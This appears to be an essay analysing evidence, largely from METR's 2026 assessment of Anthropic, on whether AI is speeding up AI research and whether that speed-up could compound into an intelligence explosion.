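When Altman said in July 2026 that the world was now in the singularity, AI already wrote most of the new code at one of the leading AI companies. A fact like that can look like the start of an intelligence explosion, but people who discuss it often mix up four claims:

1. AI writes much of the code that AI researchers use.
2. AI carries out research tasks, such as planning an experiment, running it and interpreting the result.
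3. AI makes AI progress faster than it would otherwise be.
4. Faster progress produces AI that speeds up progress still more, and this continues even without extra people or computers.

Only the fourth claim describes an explosion, and it could be false even if the other three are true. Coding may never have been the bottleneck in the research. AI may run thousands of experiments that teach researchers little. Or AI could double the pace of progress once, with no further acceleration.

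### Code

Anthropic reports that Claude wrote more than 80% of the code merged into the company's shared software in May 2026, up from the low single digits before February 2025. The company made this count itself, and a share of code is a poor measure of speed. If engineers write 100 lines a day and Claude adds 400 lines of tests and small tools that nobody would otherwise have written, Claude's share is 80%, but the engineers finish the work they were already doing no sooner.

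The total amount of code is more informative. Anthropic's staff merged eight times as much code per day in the second quarter of 2026 as they did between 2021 and 2024. Kwa (2026), a researcher at METR, asked what this implies about how much research one person gets done. He assumed that the new lines are as good as the old ones and no wordier, and found that coding agents alone must have more than doubled a researcher's output. One common economic model shows how such a result can arise. It raises the gain in coding to the power of coding's share of the work:

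gain in research output = 8^(coding's share).

Output doubles if coding is a third of the work and grows 2.8-fold if it is half. But if it takes two of Claude's lines to do the job of one old line, the gain in coding is only fourfold, and those figures drop to 1.6 and 2. Kwa notes that others at METR disagree with his assumptions and his conclusion.

Ryan Greenblatt, a researcher at Redwood Research, gave a lower estimate in *My picture of the present in AI*, which he wrote just before Anthropic announced Claude Mythos Preview. He thought AI had sped up research engineering at OpenAI and Anthropic by a factor of about 1.6, up from 1.4 at the start of 2026. Engineering is only part of research, so the effect on overall progress would be smaller.

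### Research tasks

Anthropic also tracks the share of its AI research and development that Claude "leads" under human supervision, which it calls the R&D Automation Index. In a September 2026 post on measuring the pace of AI development, Anthropic put this share at under 1% in February and 26% in August. The company notes that it used its own models to make the ratings. Generous ratings could easily inflate the share, but they are less likely to explain the whole rise if the same model rated the work throughout.

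The 26% may also be the easiest part of the work. If it took up 26% of researchers' time, Claude now did it instantly, and everything else took as long as before, research would be about 1.35 times as fast (1 ÷ 0.74). So the index can jump a lot even if research speeds up only modestly.

OpenAI announced on 6 September that it had reached its goal of an "automated research intern", which it defines as a system that works under human direction on well-defined research tasks that would take a skilled researcher a few days. This too was the company's own measurement, and OpenAI added that "people still set our research priorities". Its records of real tasks are a reason for some caution about the word "intern". By October its agents completed 35% of four-to-eight-hour tasks without help, and Help Net Security reported in September that more than half of their successes on such tasks had needed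 human intervention. A system that often needs help can still save a researcher time, but the success rate doesn't measure how much.

METR has the same difficulty with its "expenditure horizon" measure, which compares what AI agents cost with what people cost. As The Decoder explains, the measure shows a lot about what AI can do alone but very little about how much AI speeds up human researchers. Measuring that speedup would require comparing the same researchers working with and without AI. METR thinks such an experiment would be extremely informative, but it is hard to organise.

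In *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?* (July 2026), Kirgis and colleagues independently tested AI agents on whole research projects. They gave agents built on Claude Opus 4.8 the research questions from two unpublished papers for NeurIPS, a leading AI conference. The agents did all the engineering, but the papers' original authors rejected both results. Another run on one of the papers, with GPT-5.6 Sol, had a similar outcome.

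Two tests can't establish a success rate, since an AI whose work experts accept half of the time would fail both a quarter of the time. But this result is stronger evidence than two tests would usually be, because the judges worked for neither company and knew the questions better than anyone. It also fits METR's experience with models that designed new evaluations, none of which its staff found useful. In the tests and at METR, the models could carry out the work but didn't produce anything that experts considered worthwhile.

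### What METR found inside Anthropic

None of this shows whether progress itself has sped up. The most direct evidence is in METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), published on 5 November. The equivalent of about two and a half full-time METR staff worked at Anthropic for eleven weeks, according to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026). They took no payment, though Anthropic gave them free use of its models, mostly for analysing data.

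Zvi's *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* reproduces METR's summary of the information its staff could access at Anthropic. They had benchmark scores for unreleased models, figures for training compute and headcount, historical data on algorithmic efficiency, and records of spending on AI agents. They also held about 15 interviews with key employees. Anthropic withheld a few items it considered too sensitive.

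METR's main measure was Anthropic's version of the Epoch Capabilities Index. The company's progress on that index has been 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as it was before. In its system card for Claude Opus 4.7 (the report that accompanies a model's release), Anthropic estimated the earlier trend at 13.6 points a year, so the faster pace would be about 26 points a year.

A one-time jump is easy to confuse with a lasting increase in the pace of progress. Anthropic's card put Mythos Preview 5.8 points above the old trend, which is about five months of progress at the old pace. *Over Eight Months of Progress in Two* examines whether this was a temporary boost or the start of a faster trend. If later models had improved from that level at the old rate, Anthropic would have gained the five months only once. Opus 4.7 came out after Mythos Preview and scored close to the old trend, but it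 was a weaker model, so its score could not show which had happened.

The unreleased models are better evidence. The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?* reports that Anthropic finished training three of them between July and October. Zvi concedes that someone looking only at public models could argue that progress leapt once, at Mythos, and otherwise didn't change, but he thinks the internal models rule this out. Adding newer models also raised the estimated speed-up from 1.7, in Anthropic's system card for Claude Haiku 5.5, to METR's 1.9.

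The estimate still depends heavily on the analysis. Lorica (2026) reports in *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* that it ranges from 1.1 to 2.9 with different treatments of the benchmarks, and that it drops to 1.4 when METR includes models from other companies. METR offers two explanations for the drop. Anthropic's earlier scores may have understated what its models could do, which would make the later rise look too steep. Or Anthropic may tune its models less to benchmarks than its rivals do, which would make the comparison misleading. METR judges that the pace on well-specified tasks has roughly doubled, but would not be surprised by a figure of 1.3 or 3.

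The restriction to well-specified tasks matters as much as the range. Chan and Huamani explain in *Anthropic is rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls* that a program or a language model can grade these tasks. METR may therefore be overstating progress on messier work. But METR also saw evidence that the index has sometimes risen more slowly than the models' real-world effects.

Outsiders can check little of this. METR gave Anthropic a full report of about 100 pages, and Anthropic removed most of the evidence that METR had found most informative. Anthropic has a commercial reason to keep its methods secret. Sam McCandlish, one of its co-founders, also wrote in a statement reprinted in ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026) that publishing exactly what drives the speed-up would show other developers how to go faster. That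 is a real danger if the finding is right, but the secrecy leaves the public relying on METR's judgement. METR admits that much of the hidden evidence has more than one plausible interpretation.

### Did AI cause the acceleration?

Training compute is the first alternative explanation to rule out. Its steady growth cannot explain a change of pace, because it was already growing before October 2025. Suppose the index rises by the same number of points each time training compute doubles, and compute used to grow 4.5-fold a year. To double the pace, compute would have had to start growing about 20-fold (4.5²) a year. METR saw Anthropic's figures and is confident that faster growth in training compute was not the cause.

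Anthropic may have sped up for other reasons, such as hiring better researchers, running more experiments, finding better data or catching up on techniques that its rivals already used. METR thinks causes other than AI played a large part in late 2025. It guesses that AI now accounts for about 80% of the acceleration, but stresses that this number is very uncertain. If the pace is 1.9 times the old one, 80% of the extra 0.9 is 0.72, so AI alone would have raised it to about 1.7 times. With the lower estimate of 1.4, the same share would give about 1.3.

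An earlier acceleration shows why it is risky to credit AI with any speedup that remains unexplained. Epoch AI tested whether progress had sped up on four measures by fitting several curves to part of the data and checking how well each predicted the rest. Three of the measures showed strong evidence of acceleration, seemingly because of models that reason at length before they answer. On Epoch's index, progress after April 2024 was about 90% faster than before, the same ratio that METR found at Anthropic. AI could do very little AI research at the time, so people can evidently almost double the pace by finding a good new method.

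METR therefore needs evidence that connects the speed-up to the use of AI. Part of it comes from informal Slack polls of Anthropic's employees. Users of the company's most capable internal model said on average that it made them about 12 times as productive. A few months earlier, they had given about half that figure for Claude Mythos 5. METR treats the polls as very weak evidence, because people answered with little thought and an individual's productivity gain is not the same as the company's.

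Even if the staff were right about some of their work, the company as a whole could have sped up much less. If half of the work becomes 12 times as fast and the other half doesn't change, the whole becomes only about 1.85 times as fast (1 ÷ (0.5 + 0.5 ÷ 12)).

People also tend to overrate what AI does for them. In May 2026, METR (2026) surveyed people about how much AI had changed the value of their work. They estimated that AI had multiplied it by 1.3 in March 2025 and by 2 in March 2026, and they expected a factor of 2.5 by March 2027. METR's own staff gave the lowest estimates, perhaps because they knew of earlier research on this kind of error. In a trial that METR ran in early 2025, experienced programmers believed that AI had made them 20% faster when it had made them 19% slower. The tools have improved greatly since then, but nobody has shown that people now judge their effect more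 accurately.

METR also found a doubling surprising on theoretical grounds. Research has diminishing returns and depends on compute, so a large acceleration without faster growth in compute requires an even larger increase in some other input. If researchers count for a third of research input, as their share of costs suggests, doubling the pace requires eight times (2³) as much effective research labour. Greenblatt's figure of 1.6 for engineering is far below eight. Zvi reports that Greenblatt had expected AI to speed up progress by only 1.15 to 1.3 times in 2026. Todd, in *Are the last 3 months the start of an AI acceleration?*, likewise concluded earlier in the year that researchers had become noticeably more productive, but probably not enough to accelerate progress much.

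Either AI adds far more research labour than these outside observers thought, or labour matters more than its share of costs suggests, or AI caused less of the speed-up than METR guesses. METR's staff saw records that could help to decide between these explanations, and most of those who worked on the project came to accept a doubling, despite disagreements within the team. It is therefore more likely than not that AI has already sped up progress at Anthropic to some degree, but the 80% figure is much less certain.

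### Do METR and Anthropic disagree?

Anthropic's public statements were more cautious than METR's. In its August 2026 risk report, the company acknowledged a significant speed-up from AI, "but not yet by a factor of 2". In September it still reported no sustained doubling of the pace. METR judged that the August report "overall understates the level of acceleration that was occurring", according to KSL's *Anthropic rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls, research group says*.

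These statements differ much more in wording than in the numbers behind them. *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) compares the public report with the private version that METR read. In the private version, Anthropic's central estimate of the acceleration was just below a factor of two. The company thought this estimate was more likely too high than too low, but that the true factor could plausibly exceed two. METR calculated an acceleration of 1.97 from one of the company's leading indicators, and suggested that "roughly two" would have been more informative than "less than two".

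That seems right, because an uncertainty range of 1.3 to 3 is too wide to distinguish 1.97 from 2, so the measurements do not conflict. METR also had scores from newer models than Anthropic had in August. But readers of the public report could easily have concluded that the company was well short of a doubling.

The exact figure matters because Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy attaches a threshold to it. As Cotra (2026) explains in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*, the threshold is met if Anthropic observes or expects overall progress at twice the fastest sustained rate from before AI contributed much to the research, and if it is plausible that the cause is AI's automation of research rather than, for example, faster growth in compute. Anthropic wrote in early November, in the filing for its planned share sale, that it "may imminently meet" the threshold.

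Cotra thinks Anthropic has already crossed it. She now works at METR but had no part in the investigation and did not see the unredacted report. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) says the company's mid-July models had plausibly crossed it, but agrees that the risk of catastrophe from them was low. The policy's wording favours Cotra, since it requires only a plausible attribution to AI. Anthropic's best defence is the word "overall", because METR measured progress mainly on tasks that are easy to grade. McCandlish has promised the company's own analysis within weeks.

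The dispute matters even without an intelligence explosion. If two years of progress happen in one, people have half as long to test each new level of ability, even if the pace never rises again. In its May review of an earlier Anthropic risk report, METR (2026) had already objected that the company overlooked how much AI might accelerate research before automating it fully. METR also found that Anthropic had counted one missing answer in a staff survey as a "no".

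### Is the faster pace feeding on itself?

The evidence so far concerns a single change of pace. METR's figure of 1.9 compares progress over the whole period since October 2025 with progress before it, so it cannot show whether progress was still speeding up at the end of that period. METR saw signs that some growth rates had risen further, but it has not published enough evidence for others to judge them.

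A doubled pace fits a feedback loop too weak to sustain itself. If AI has raised the pace to 1.7 times the old one, the formula 1 ÷ (1 − strength) gives the loop a strength of about 0.4, well below the 1 needed for an explosion. This is higher than Naam's estimate and lower than the one from Cunningham and colleagues. The true strength could be greater, because the formula describes the loop's final effect, which a loop that has only just started will not have reached. Better models may also strengthen the loop.

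Cotra writes that if the acceleration compounds, a naive extrapolation has superintelligence arriving within a year. A simple calculation gives a similar date. If the pace took one year to double, and each further doubling takes half as long as the last, all the further doublings will be over within another year. As in Yudkowsky's 1996 argument about computing speed, the weak point is the assumption that every doubling requires the same amount of progress.

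The table compares this path with two slower ones. All three start at twice the old pace, which is taken to be 13.6 index points a year.

| What happens to the pace | Pace after 6 months | Pace after 1 year | Index points gained in 6 months |
|---|---|---|---|
| It stays where it is | 2 | 2 | about 14 |
| It doubles every year | 2.8 | 4 | about 16 |
| Each doubling takes half as long | 4 | infinite | about 19 |

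After six months, the explosive path is only five points ahead of the path with no further acceleration. Mythos Preview alone was 5.8 points above its trend, so one outlier could hide or create a difference of that size. Benchmark scores would therefore clearly show an explosion only late in the process, if at all. Direct records of research, such as how long it takes to reach a fixed gain in efficiency, might show a change sooner, but Anthropic keeps those records secret.

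METR found no bottleneck in algorithms, compute or data that would stop further progress in the next 12 months. This is only weak evidence against a slowdown soon, because METR's view of the bottlenecks changed several times during the investigation and it is not confident in the result. A lack of bottlenecks also wouldn't show that AI development has become a self-sustaining loop, since progress could continue at twice the old pace for years without meeting any.

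Zvi reads the evidence more boldly and thinks a naive extrapolation puts fully automated AI research less than a year away. He also thinks events are several months ahead of *AI 2027*, a scenario in which AI takes over AI research during 2027. He quotes Todd, who extrapolated Anthropic's automation data and now expects Claude to lead the company's research by mid-2027 and perhaps to do nearly all of it by the end of that year.

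The two end points of the automation index fit a wide range of dates. A straight line from 1% in February 2026 to 26% in August reaches 50% in February 2027 and 100% a year later. An S-curve through the same points would have reached 50% in October 2026 and would pass 90% in February 2027. Neither curve accounts for the possibility that the last part of the work is the hardest. The study by Kirgis and colleagues gives a reason to take that possibility seriously, because the agents in the rejected projects failed at the work that remains after the engineering is done.

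Others expect automating research to take somewhat longer. OpenAI aims to have an automated AI researcher by March 2028. In September 2026 more than twenty researchers published a joint paper on the subject, including Geoffrey Hinton, Yoshua Bengio, Jakub Pachocki of OpenAI and Jack Clark of Anthropic. According to the Brazilian magazine Exame, they wrote that some tentative extrapolations suggest that by mid-2028 AI could automate research projects lasting months. Time horizons would reach about that length by then if they kept doubling every four months, so the estimate is probably not independent support for that trend.

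Even if these forecasts of AI that can do research are right, the pace need not keep rising afterwards. McCandlish describes the present more modestly than Altman does. He wrote that AI is speeding up Anthropic's research, "but it's hard to say exactly how much", and noted METR's conclusion that AI can't yet make the most important contributions to training models on its own.
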